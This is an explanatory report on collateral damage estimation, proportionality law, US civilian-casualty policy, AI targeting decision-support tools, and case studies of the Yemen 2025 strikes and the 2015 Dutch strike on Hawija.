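# Collateral damage estimation and AI targeting tools

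## The law of proportionality and the uncertainty it leaves

Collateral damage estimation (CDE) is how armed forces predict, before an attack, how many civilians it may kill or injure, and choose weapons to reduce that harm. Under the legal rule of proportionality, a commander uses the estimate to judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive given what the attack is likely to gain. Armed forces now also use artificial intelligence software to help find and assess targets, reportedly in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and its output informs the same judgement.

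The written rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack that may be expected to kill or injure civilians, or damage civilian property, to a degree "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, planners must not launch such an attack, and must cancel or suspend one already under way if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The United States never joined the Protocol but accepts most of the relevant articles as customary law, which binds states without a treaty (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019, *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*). Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, conclude from state practice that the rule is customary law in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

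The proportionality rule applies only when the target itself is lawful. Attackers may never aim at civilians, however much they would gain by it. The rule covers civilians near a military objective (a person or object that forces may lawfully attack), and it allows some attacks that are expected to kill them.

### What goes on each side

Death, injury and damage to civilian objects count as civilian harm. Inconvenience counts only if it leads to one of these. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid in midwinter, after which people freeze to death. Lawyers disagree about how much indirect harm an attacker must consider. The US Defense Department's law of war manual excludes "remote" harm on the ground that nobody can predict it well, while Schmitt and Schauss would include any foreseeable indirect harm.

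In June 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Université Laval brought around 20 military, academic and government experts to Quebec to discuss these questions. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, the meeting's report, edited by Gisel, says the experts generally agreed that every civilian life weighs the same in law, whether the person is old or young, friendly or hostile. One expert wanted an exception for medical staff. A few remarked that, in practice, commanders hesitate more when they expect to harm children.

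The military advantage weighed against civilian harm must be "concrete and direct", which the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol takes to mean substantial and relatively close. Political gains, economic gains and lower morale among enemy civilians don't qualify. Many states add that the advantage should be judged for the attack as a whole. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, for instance, the Allies bombed bridges and fuel dumps in the Pas de Calais mainly to make the Germans expect an invasion there, so the value of those raids lay in the deception. Taken far enough, this reasoning would let a commander weigh the progress of an entire war against the deaths from one bomb, and several of the lawyers Gisel cites want firm limits on it.

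The treaty doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Some delegates at the conference that drafted it, between 1974 and 1977, objected correctly that the rule would require comparing things with no common unit, such as a dead bystander and a destroyed radio relay. The relay's military value also changes from war to war, and from week to week within a war, depending on whether the enemy has a spare. A fixed number of permitted civilian deaths per enemy commander would therefore be wrong in most cases.

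Military manuals mostly illustrate the rule with easy examples, such as bombarding a village to kill a single sniper (disproportionate) or bombing an ammunition dump while a farmer ploughs the next field (proportionate). Participants at the Quebec meeting considered a harder case, an attack expected to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then leader of the Islamic State group, along with two junior commanders and about 15 civilians. The expert who discussed the case saw no clear answer. Most of the others thought the law could work with that much room for judgement, though some had seen militaries give radically different answers to the same scenario. A Chatham House analysis (2018) describes the balancing as "extremely complex as a matter of law and practice".

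Schmitt and Schauss, following a Harvard manual on air warfare, take "excessive" to mean a significant imbalance between expected harm and anticipated advantage. It is fairly clear that harm only slightly greater than the advantage does not qualify.

### What a reasonable commander should have known

Courts and investigators judge the decision to attack by what the attacker could know beforehand. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal proposed the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard. In its 2003 judgment in the Galić case, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

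A high death toll therefore does not by itself prove a violation, and a lucky outcome does not excuse an attacker who ignored obvious danger. *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (Chapa, 2024) uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between acts that are right relative to the evidence and acts that are right relative to the facts. Only the evidence can guide a commander in advance. Chapa adds that militaries have a moral duty to bring the evidence closer to the facts by improving the predictions that commanders receive.

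The standard also places some demands on commanders here, because "reasonable use" includes what the commander ought to have found out. One of the Quebec experts argued that commanders ought to change their expectations for the next strike when assessments of past strikes repeatedly show results that differ from the predictions. A force that never compares its estimates with what happened has a weak case that those estimates are reasonable.

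### Precautions are a separate duty

An attack can pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful. Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and tactics to avoid or minimise civilian harm. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations such as the risk to the attacker's own troops.

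Suppose planners expect a strike to kill two civilians and judge that this is not excessive. Using the planned bomb is still unlawful if a smaller one would achieve the same military result, spare both people, and be feasible to use. Much of the work in a collateral damage estimate is searching for a weapon or angle of attack that does less harm.

In practice, the duties of proportionality and precaution can be hard to separate. According to the Quebec experts, US planners assess proportionality last, after taking all feasible precautions. Some European forces assess it early and then repeatedly. Some of the experts preferred the American order because it saves effort. Others worried that staff would come to regard a strike as proportionate merely because they had done what they could to limit the harm.

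### How much doubt the law tolerates

Articles 50 and 52 of the Protocol require attackers, in case of doubt, to presume that a person is a civilian and that a house or a school is not in military use. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption, a point the negotiators left open. The British manual uses the phrase "substantial doubt" and adds that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

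Schmitt, a professor of international law, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, conclude that no single threshold of certainty exists. In their account the tolerable doubt moves with the stakes: the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express the test for identifying a target as an inequality:

*value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of that harm*

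The probability on the left is itself a product. It combines the chance that the target is what the attacker believes, the chance that the weapon kills or destroys it, and how closely that result connects to the effect the attacker wants. Killing a commander whom the group can replace in a week scores badly on the last of these. For proportionality, an attack is unlawful when

*the sum, over every civilian and civilian object at risk, of (value × probability of harm)*

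is excessive relative to the value of the desired effect times its probability. Schmitt and Schauss insist that these formulas are aids to thought, and that nobody can put real numbers into them.

Schmitt and Schauss argue against a threshold largely because of how it would treat unlikely harm. If the cut-off were 50 percent, a 40 percent chance of killing a family would not be weighed at all. If every harm that is more than speculative counted in full, a small chance of harm could block an important attack. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, records a split among its experts on this point. The majority held that harm is either expected, and counts in full, or speculative, and does not count. Schmitt and Schauss side with the minority, who would discount harm according to its probability, and they note that commanders already do something similar.

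Multiplying the number of possible civilian deaths by their probability gives the same result for a strike that is certain to kill one civilian and a strike with a one-in-ten chance of killing ten. A commander may have good reason to treat those two strikes differently.

Other scholars ask for stronger evidence. Geoffrey Corn borrows tiers of evidence from US constitutional law, starting at reasonable suspicion for ordinary enemy troops and equipment and rising for civilians who take part in the fighting. Adil Haque goes further and argues that an attacker must at least reasonably believe that a person is a lawful target before attacking them. The evidence for that belief must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be solid enough to support any belief at all. Above this minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the target's military value falls, because Haque considers mistakenly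 killing an innocent person worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one.

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a man is an insurgent leader and a 60 percent chance that he is a civilian. On some scale, a leader's death is worth 10 and the mistaken death of a civilian counts as 3. Assume too that the weapon is certain to kill and that a leader's death is certain to have the desired effect. The expected benefit is then 4 (0.4 × 10) and the expected harm is 1.8 (0.6 × 3), so the attack may go ahead under the inequality. Haque would forbid it however much the leader was worth, because the man is more likely to be a civilian.

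Schmitt and Schauss probably give the better description of how states now read the law. The British position fits their account, and so does ICRC guidance that ties the acceptable level of doubt to urgency, available intelligence and the harm a mistake would do. But their sliding scale allows the most doubt when the attacker itself rates the target most valuable. They soften this by holding that the attacker must keep using every feasible means to verify the target as long as any doubt beyond speculation remains.

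Governments can also adopt a threshold as policy. US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq used positive identification, meaning "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack was a lawful military target. In 2013, the White House required "near certainty" about the target in counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, and the same certainty that no non-combatants would die. Schmitt and Schauss regard such standards as policy choices and dislike the word "positive" because it suggests that the law sets a fixed level of certainty.

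### Three kinds of uncertainty in one strike

In an imagined strike, a force plans to drop one guided bomb at night on a two-storey house in a town. An informant reported some days ago that an armed group uses the house as a command post.

Engineers can measure how accurately a type of bomb lands by dropping many of them and recording the misses. They usually summarize the results as the circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half the bombs fall. Chapa puts this at about 1,200 feet for American bombing in the Second World War and 25 feet for laser-guided bombs in Vietnam. In one 1944 raid on a Japanese steelworks, 47 bombers dropped 376 bombs and only one hit the target area. Even when the radius is small, half the bombs fall outside it, and bombs can be less accurate in combat than in tests. Chapa's figure of 30 feet for unguided bombs in the 1991 Gulf War, for example,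 comes from low-altitude training in peacetime. Still, planners have data from repeated trials and can add a margin for error.

The number of people asleep in the house is a *poorly known quantity*. A true number exists, and more watching would narrow the range. But planners cannot repeat the night a hundred times to collect data, and an overhead camera cannot see through the roof. They might estimate from the size of the house, or from how many people went in before dark, that between three and twelve people are asleep inside.

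Planners face *deep uncertainty* about whether the house is a command post at all, meaning that the possible outcomes or their probabilities are unknown or disputed. The informant may be mistaken or lying, or the information may be out of date. Two analysts with the same file could put the chance at 50 and 90 percent, and no set of past trials would settle which of them is right. An error here also affects the reasoning more than an error about the bomb or the headcount. If the house is an ordinary home, striking it brings no military advantage, and everyone the planners had counted as a fighter is a civilian. Better guidance doesn't help, because the bomb would still hit the wrong house.

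All of these would enter Schmitt and Schauss's formulas in the same form, as probabilities.

### Where the estimate and the software come in

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses published military doctrine into a four-phase targeting cycle. Commanders set objectives, staff identify targets and select the means of attack, the force carries out the mission, and staff assess the results. The collateral damage estimate belongs mainly to the second phase, where planners match weapons to targets, but it can come up again in the third if civilians appear unexpectedly. The Quebec experts agreed that when targets appear at short notice, a force still has to make an estimate with whatever information it has, although troops under fire usually cannot.

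The estimate gives the expected civilian harm, which is one side of the proportionality comparison, but it does not determine whether that harm is excessive. Gisel's report describes the estimate as a scientific and statistical tool that commanders understand to be different from the legal assessment.

A decision-support system is software that gives people information, estimates or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun write that decision-support systems describe (for example, by filtering and flagging intelligence), predict (for example, where enemy troops will move) and recommend actions. Whether software could also do the legal weighing is a separate dispute.

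In the imagined strike, such a system might flag the house as a command post, predict how many people sleep there and recommend a bomb. If it gives the identification a score of 87 percent, that number will look much like the bomb's tested accuracy, but without comparable testing to support it. A false identification harms nobody until a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun worry that people will rely on the output so heavily when they make legal assessments that they become passive approvers. Chapa proposes better algorithms and enough training for commanders to recognise when a system is likely to fail.

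## Casualty thresholds and the record of accuracy

Until 2018, US forces also used the casualty estimate, the number of civilian casualties that planners calculate for a strike, to decide who could approve it. Senior leaders set a threshold in advance, the non-combatant casualty cutoff value (NCV), for an operation or a kind of target. The commander running the strike could approve it if the estimate was at or below the NCV, but otherwise had to ask someone more senior. The trade publication Defense Daily reported in June 2021 that this could be the head of the air operations centre, the commander for the whole region, the defense secretary or the president.

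A commander had to weigh a strike's expected civilian harm against its military advantage whether or not the strike exceeded the casualty threshold. The threshold did not determine whether the strike was lawful, only which commander made that judgment and how many other people reviewed the plan first.

Suppose the casualty threshold is 10. One planner assumes that 36 people are inside the area the bomb will affect. Planners using the US method count either all or a quarter of the people in such an area as casualties, and in this case they count a quarter. The estimate is 9, so the local commander can approve the strike. Another planner with the same video assumes 44 people. The estimate is then 11, and the request goes to a more senior officer with more lawyers, more analysts and probably more time. Nobody watching a town from the air can reliably tell 36 people from 44, but only the higher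 estimate gets the extra review. The rule also gives a planner in a hurry a reason to prefer the lower headcount.

Under a casualty threshold of zero, the lowest possible, a strike needs higher-level approval only if planners think a civilian is there. If they believe a house holds only fighters, their estimate is zero, even if there are families in the basement.

### From 30 in Iraq to removal in 2018

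Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, traces the cutoff value to the first night of the war in Afghanistan, 7 October 2001. Gersten, who then headed the cell that ran the armed Predator drones, told Defense Daily that a drone had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, walking out of a house in Kandahar with four people he took for bodyguards. A lawyer at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East and Afghanistan, said nobody could prove they were bodyguards and refused the strike. Omar drove away, and US forces never caught him.

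Some months later, Gersten says, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. If the value was 6 and four people stood near the target, the commander could fire and the lawyers would have to stand down. This account comes from one participant, who was plainly still annoyed with the lawyers. If he is right, the value began as a way to get strikes approved. It also meant that nobody had to answer the lawyer's question about whether the four were bodyguards, because a value of 6 allowed the strike even if they were all civilians.

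Rules of engagement are mostly classified, so the known values come from officials' recollections and from scholars. For the invasion of Iraq in 2003 the usual figure is 30. Some accounts give 29, probably because they take 30 as the first estimate that needed higher approval. In Afghanistan in 2009 the reported value was 1. (Israeli forces reportedly set much higher limits for some targets in Gaza after October 2023.)

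In the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the value for most targets was zero for much of the Obama administration, until commanders got looser rules at the end of 2016. The value also varied with the target. Gersten, by then a deputy commander in that campaign, said it would be 30 for someone like Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

When Gersten needed a value of 14 or 15 for a strike, which was above the threshold, he would call his superior, who eventually told him to call Central Command directly. He recalled waking its commander, Lloyd Austin, in the middle of the night to ask for 15. By his account, Austin agreed "100 times out of 100", a figure of speech rather than a count, and told him to do what he saw best. Gersten also said that discussions could take hours when there was time. But if urgent requests were always granted, the extra scrutiny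 above the threshold may often have consisted of a short phone call.

The Pentagon dropped the value from the April 2018 edition of its instruction on collateral damage estimation. "We did not find them to be either effective or useful," spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily. The change attracted little attention for three years.

### Whether to keep such a value

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights until 2018, called the value a "forcing mechanism". She argued that without one, nothing obliges leaders to discuss before a war how much civilian harm they would accept. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, thought the value mattered most in air campaigns, where the people ordering strikes never meet the population below.

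Woods also said there was strong evidence that civilians fare better when the value is lower. This is plausible but hard to prove, because the value tends to change when the fighting does. In the war against Islamic State, the rules loosened just as the battle moved into the dense streets of west Mosul, so deaths would probably have risen there under the old value too.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a value of zero went far beyond what the law requires. He argued that slower strikes prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Gersten complained that nobody setting a number in an office can anticipate a decision that a commander has to make in seconds. Deptula's argument is stronger against a value of zero than against having any value. Gersten's is harder to answer, though the value left the decision with commanders and required some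 of them to ask for approval.

Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who later investigated strikes for the United Nations, objected that nobody checked the estimates against actual deaths, so nobody knew whether the number that triggered the rule was accurate. This seems to be the best argument against the cutoff, but it applies equally to the casualty estimates, which the Pentagon kept. After 2018, commanders still received unchecked estimates, but a strike with a high estimate was no longer automatically referred to a more senior officer. On balance, some automatic referral seems better than none, as long as nobody mistakes the cutoff for a quota.

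### Nobody has calibrated the estimates

The best-known criticism of the estimates' accuracy dates from March 2018, when Larry Lewis and Ryan Goodman wrote in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* that the formal process, "as rigorous as it is", had "never been calibrated with real world data". Calibration here means comparing predictions with the results of many strikes. Lewis and Goodman pointed out that it could help commanders as well as civilians. Correcting overestimates of deaths in some kinds of strike would keep forces from holding back unnecessarily, and correcting underestimates in others would save lives.

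The sentence was the judgement of two outside experts, not an official finding, although Defense Daily later described the article as a "follow-on study" to work for the Joint Staff, the staff of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Lewis knew the process well, having co-written a 2010 study for the Joint Staff that had already called for checking the estimation tools against real strikes.

The Joint Staff's 2018 review covered air and artillery strikes in the Middle East, Afghanistan and Africa from 2015 to 2017. The review's tasks, listed in the Department of Defense's *Report on Civilian Casualty Policy* (2019), concerned oversight, reporting, investigation and payments to victims, and did not include testing the estimates made before strikes.

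In response to the criticism, Pentagon officials wrote in the 2019 report that they routinely update the instruction on collateral damage estimation, including with lessons from operations in Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and Syria, and in 2021 Howard told Defense Daily that the process was rigorous. He added that it was generally impractical to produce statistics on how far a particular software tool reduced civilian casualties, because so many other things affect the outcome, including the enemy's conduct.

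Both statements could be true without answering Lewis and Goodman. Engineers can update the blast data for every bomb in the inventory while the assumptions about how many people live in a house stay wrong. Garlasco recalled using historical census figures for Iraq in 2003, and was sure they were very old. Howard's point about causes is reasonable if the aim is to credit one tool with saving lives, but calibration only requires someone to record the estimate for each strike, find out how many people died, and check whether the two agree over a few hundred cases. Lewis told Defense Daily that this was practical and that observed differences between predicted and actual harm made it necessary. He said nobody had done it because no office was responsible for such work and nobody had money for it.

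The count of actual deaths may also be wrong. In *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, a study that Congress required, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) concluded that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, especially in strikes on buildings. Video from above may show several bodies in a street but miss dozens under the rubble. McNerney and colleagues also found that officials often rejected outside reports of civilian harm without asking the people who made them for more information, and that the standard for accepting a report was higher in practice than the Pentagon advertised.

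If forces miss most of the deaths inside buildings, low casualty estimates for strikes on buildings will look accurate. Lewis and Goodman call this a vicious cycle because undercounting deaths after one strike makes planners too confident about the next. A calibration study that relied only on the military's own counts could therefore do harm by making an inaccurate method look reliable.

### What the accuracy figures count

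Most of the numbers that people quote about the accuracy of air strikes don't measure the accuracy of collateral damage estimates. One of the more useful numbers comes from the 2018 Joint Staff review and is repeated by McNerney and colleagues. The review found that outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. That total includes only casualties that the military eventually accepted, so it leaves out everyone whose death went unreported and everyone in a report that officials rejected. The military had therefore found 42 percent of the accepted total by itself, and a smaller share, possibly much smaller, of all the people its strikes killed or injured.

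Two New York Times investigations examined the strikes themselves. For the first, published in November 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. In the areas they studied most closely, they identified 103 strikes by the US-led coalition and found that one in five had killed a civilian. This rate was 31 times higher than the coalition's figures implied, which was about one strike in 157. They wrote that the campaign "may be the least transparent war in recent American history".

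These two rates also have different denominators. The coalition's covers the whole campaign, including strikes on empty desert, while Khan and Gopal studied places where people lived. That difference must explain some of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain a factor of 31.

For the investigation published in December 2021, Khan used freedom of information requests and lawsuits to obtain more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties. Officials had judged 216 of the reports credible. The files record how the military reasoned about individual strikes, so they are useful for finding the causes of errors. But they can't be used to calculate an error rate for the estimates, because the military wrote assessments only where someone had reported harm.

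A more recent figure errs in the opposite direction. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, spoke of "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" that US forces had used in that year's war with Iran. The ratio of one to 13,629 is not a casualty rate, because a single investigation may concern any number of deaths. Cooper also said that the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. By July, Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in Iran since the war began, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

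A fair test of accuracy would investigate, on the ground, at least a random sample of all strikes that had an estimate, whether or not anyone complained afterwards. It would count civilian deaths as well as strikes. Suppose 1,000 strikes each had an estimate of zero civilian deaths. If 980 killed no civilians and the other 20 killed 50 each, the estimates would be correct for 98 percent of strikes but too low by 1,000 deaths in total.

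### Yemen in 2025

The Pentagon's largest recent admissions come from a seven-week bombing campaign against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. Congress requires a yearly account of civilian casualties. In the one for 2025, the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, the Pentagon (which now also uses the name Department of War) accepted responsibility for 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in three attacks:

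- 6 April, the capital, Sanaa: 5 killed and 25 injured.
- 17 April, the port of Ras Isa: 80 killed and 171 injured.
- 28 April, a migrant detention centre in Saada: 68 killed and 47 injured.

The text of the report reverses the two Saada figures, but the table gives 68 dead and matches the totals.

Outside groups reached similar numbers for the two deadliest attacks. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) puts the toll at Ras Isa at no fewer than 84. Researchers from the Costs of War Project at Brown University and the Yemeni organisation Mwatana interviewed people and collected death certificates. They counted 80 deaths at the port and 68 at the detention centre, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. airstrikes targeting Houthis killed scores of civilians in Yemen* (2026). For the attack in Sanaa, the Pentagon's count of five is slightly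 above the three or four that Airwars first found.

The counts of civilian deaths differ for the campaign as a whole. Airwars documented at least 224 in at least 30 incidents, while the Pentagon counted 153 in three. Costs of War and Mwatana counted 208. Most of the gap seems to come from smaller attacks, since the figures for the big ones nearly agree. Central Command was still assessing 15 of the smaller attacks in February 2026.

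The Pentagon and its critics roughly agree on how many people died at Ras Isa and Saada. Checking the accuracy of the Pentagon's estimates would require comparing these death tolls with the numbers it predicted before the strikes. The annual report contains no pre-strike estimate for any of the three attacks, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one elsewhere.

This affects what one concludes about Ras Isa, where most of the dead worked at the port. If planners expected around 80 deaths, the estimate was good, and the dispute is over whether destroying the port justified that many deaths. If they expected none, or five, the commander relied on a wrong estimate and the method needs to be fixed. The public record is consistent with either account. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants both this attack and the one on the detention centre investigated as possible war crimes, and an investigator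 would have to start by establishing what planners expected.

The detention centre case may be a different kind of failure. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who advised on the law of war, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Red Cross officials had routinely visited the site and that Central Command should have known it was off-limits. If planners mistook the buildings for a military site, they may have counted few or no civilians inside, and a better casualty formula would not have helped.

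The military also reviewed the three attacks from a distance. The units involved interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites because the areas were contested, so reviewers worked from intelligence, imagery and public sources. Garlasco, who had investigated air strikes in hostile territory for the United Nations, said in 2021 that if the UN could do such investigations, the Pentagon could too.

### Reviews after a strike, and the cuts

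The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction that applies across the armed forces, governs those reviews. In July 2024, the Joint Staff issued a more detailed instruction for carrying it out. The Department of War's annual report describes the procedure. When a command receives a report of harm, staff first look for US operations that match the place and time. If they find none, they can recommend stopping there. Otherwise, a unit that took no part in the attack assesses whether it is "more likely than not" that civilians were harmed. The commander can then order a fuller investigation.

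These assessments have six official purposes, including establishing whether harm occurred, recording its causes and helping the force learn. Comparing the result with the pre-strike estimate is not one of them, although reviewers may use planning data and "learning" is broad enough to include it. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the 2024 instruction lacks the minimum standards for assessments that the Joint Staff was supposed to include, such as a fixed list of questions and of sources to consult. Without a standard set of questions, even a complete archive of assessments would be hard to turn into statistics.

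Both instructions grew out of an August 2022 action plan that set the Pentagon 11 objectives and 133 actions to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train staff and study past incidents, and a database for all commands to record harm in the same format. The inspector general judged in his report of 13 May 2026 that more than half of the objectives were mostly complete by February 2025. That month, senior officials proposed shrinking or abolishing the centre, and the Army also proposed scrapping the plan and the 2023 instruction. As of April 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced no decision, but commands had acted as if he had. They reassigned staff, the steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for the database. By the plan's deadline at the end of September 2025, the Pentagon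 had not fully met any of the 11 objectives.

Besides the cuts, the inspector general blamed slow hiring and a steering committee that did not specify who was responsible for each action until December 2024. The database was due to open in October 2025, but testers had found it unusable. The Joint Staff had also never defined the level of certainty that intelligence must provide for positive identification of a target, although the inspector general thought the plan required it to. The Joint Staff disputed that reading of the plan and several of the other criticisms.

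Staff losses were severe by every count, though the counts differ. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), an article by ProPublica reporters, reports that the whole programme had a little under 200 staff before the cuts and around two dozen, some of them part-time, when the Iran war began. Central Command's civilian-protection staff fell from 16 (10, according to Cooper) to one, after the command had told Hegseth's office that it needed at least nine. The centre itself went from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept.

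Senior officers had opposed this. When Hegseth asked the commands in early 2025 to choose among three sizes of staff cut, nine picked the smallest, which was still 65 percent, and two refused all three. Defense One quotes a Central Command memo warning of "an increased risk of target misidentification". The Ras Isa and Saada strikes followed weeks later. The timing suggests a connection, and Saada in particular looks like the kind of error the memo warned about, but no published investigation has shown that the missing staff would have caught either mistake. An official told The Intercept that when the centre tried to examine strikes from the Yemen campaign, it was "boxed out".

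The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may not be complying with a policy that federal law requires it to have, and recommended a plan to fix this. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, saw no need for a plan. He replied that the Pentagon had satisfied one law by appointing a senior official for civilian casualties and the other by keeping the centre open with full-time staff. The inspector general rejected this because the laws also assign duties to the official and the centre. In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size, and the commanders backed the proposal.

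The centre's annual report, obtained by The Intercept, describes a prototype AI assistant that analyses data about civilians in an area of operations. In an Army exercise, the assistant cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent, and several more units have asked for it. The time saved doesn't show whether the assessments are right. To check that, the Army would need records of what happened to civilians in past strikes, and it has stopped paying for the database meant to hold them.

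## The strikes on Hawija in 2015 and Mosul in 2017

The public record of the Yemen strikes contains death tolls but no casualty estimates made beforehand. Both are available for one earlier strike, in June 2015, when Dutch F-16s bombed a car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The planners had expected no civilian deaths, but the US military later recorded 70. In March 2017 a single US bomb, aimed at two snipers in a house in Mosul, led to the deaths of 105 civilians. In both cases, official investigators blamed secondary explosions, which occur when a weapon sets off explosives at the target.

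### The plan for Hawija

Much of the public information about the Hawija strike comes from an independent Dutch inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025). Its members interviewed the officers involved, compared two partly blacked-out versions of a US investigation, and visited the town.

Islamic State had captured Hawija in June 2014 and used a group of warehouses there to build car bombs. US analysts found the site that December. It stood in an industrial zone, with three residential neighbourhoods in a half circle around it. US planners judged that destroying it would "moderately degrade" Islamic State's ability to make car bombs for its attacks around Baiji, the site of Iraq's largest oil refinery.

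The planners knew the warehouses contained explosives. Their files described the site as a car-bomb factory and weapons store, and about six observations in April and May 2015 had found signs of home-made explosives, but the files did not give a quantity. The CIA confirmed the target using four human sources, but noted "the potential for collateral damage based on the adjacent residential neighbourhood".

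The first plan called for five 500-pound bombs. The US method has five levels of analysis, and planners calculate casualties only at the last. At that level, they rated this plan "High", meaning that they expected civilian deaths. The coalition's casualty threshold was then zero, so the planners switched to one 500-pound bomb and five Small Diameter Bombs, which are 250-pound guided weapons that throw fewer fragments. They rated the new plan "Low". They expected damage to neighbouring buildings, the nearest about 12 metres away, but no civilian deaths at night. By day they expected one, the site's guard.

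That estimate of zero covered only damage from the six bombs themselves. The US instruction in force at the time stated that the method "does not account for secondary explosions", because nobody could consistently measure or predict the damage from them. A planner could therefore follow the method correctly and still get zero for a building full of explosives. The instruction left commanders to assess that risk using their experience and judgement.

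The American officer in charge of the calculation told US investigators that it was "a perfectly accurate CDE call". He was probably right by the rules of the method. He also complained that the people who requested strikes commonly wanted both a building completely destroyed and a "Low" result. He had found it "foolish" to use Small Diameter Bombs on this structure because they were the wrong tool for it, but they produced the required "Low" result. Attackers are legally supposed to look for a less harmful weapon, but changing the weapons could reduce only the harm the weapons themselves caused.

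### An estimate made by an ally

Only the Americans and the Dutch had Small Diameter Bombs, and the Americans were probably using theirs in Syria, so the coalition asked the Netherlands to carry out the attack. Coalition countries appointed "red card holders", officers who could refuse a strike on their government's behalf. The two Dutch red card holders at the air operations centre in Qatar, both pilots, could accept a strike with a "Low" result on their own authority, but had to refuse a strike with a "High" result or consult their superiors. One of them recalled that the Netherlands had declined a strike on a chlorine gas plant after such a consultation.

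The Dutch decision therefore depended heavily on the American result, which the two officers could do little to check. The Netherlands does not belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Dutch officers received excerpts from intelligence reports with the sensitive parts removed, and sometimes an American colleague let them read something over his shoulder. They did not know of the CIA's remark about the neighbourhood. The Americans blacked it out in the copy of their investigation that the Dutch defence ministry received in January 2016, and the ministry first read the remark in 2020.

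The Dutch had also sent too few people to Qatar to make good use of the information they could access. Their legal adviser was in Jordan with the aircraft until late June 2015, and no expert from Dutch military intelligence joined the centre until mid-2016. Denmark, which had the same restricted access, sent a red card holder, a lawyer and an intelligence officer from the start. A Danish officer told the commission that when Denmark refused a mission, it was usually because its intelligence officer found the evidence too weak.

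The red card holders changed only the time of the attack, which the draft plan set for nine in the evening. One of them pointed out that people go outside at that hour to cool down. He also remembered that worshippers from a mosque might walk home through the industrial zone. The American planner resisted at first, because a new time meant rearranging a tanker aircraft, but then moved the attack to midnight.

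The zone probably did not empty after dark, which weakens the case for striking at midnight. People lived and worked there, and some of them had fled fighting elsewhere and become stuck in Hawija when Islamic State took over. A businessman told the commission that he had let displaced people use one of his buildings, and he named a wool factory and a car dealership close to the target where others could have found shelter. He said these people guarded the premises at night and did odd jobs by day. An Iraqi informant denied that any displaced people were staying in the zone, but several property owners contradicted him, and the commission considered it very plausible that displaced people were there. If the owners are right, people were sleeping beside the target, although the estimate allowed for a guard by day and nobody at night.

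The commission concluded that a well-prepared Dutch detachment should have known that people live in the industrial zones of Iraqi towns. It did not accuse the Americans of deliberately hiding anything.

In the last days of May, the plan went through a working group, two boards, the air operations centre and the Dutch officers. The Dutch detachment commander told the commission that if the Americans considered a target good enough, the Netherlands would attack it. Neither red card holder separately assessed secondary explosions. The later approvals relied on the same American estimate, so they provided much less assurance than the same number of independent reviews would have.

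### The explosion and the inquiries

Two F-16s released their bombs at two minutes past midnight on 3 June. The 500-pound bomb hit first and failed to explode. A moment later the first Small Diameter Bomb struck. An enormous explosion followed, and smoke and dust kept the pilots from seeing the other four land. *Ten years after Hawija*, a timeline by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that the pilots immediately reported suspected collateral damage.

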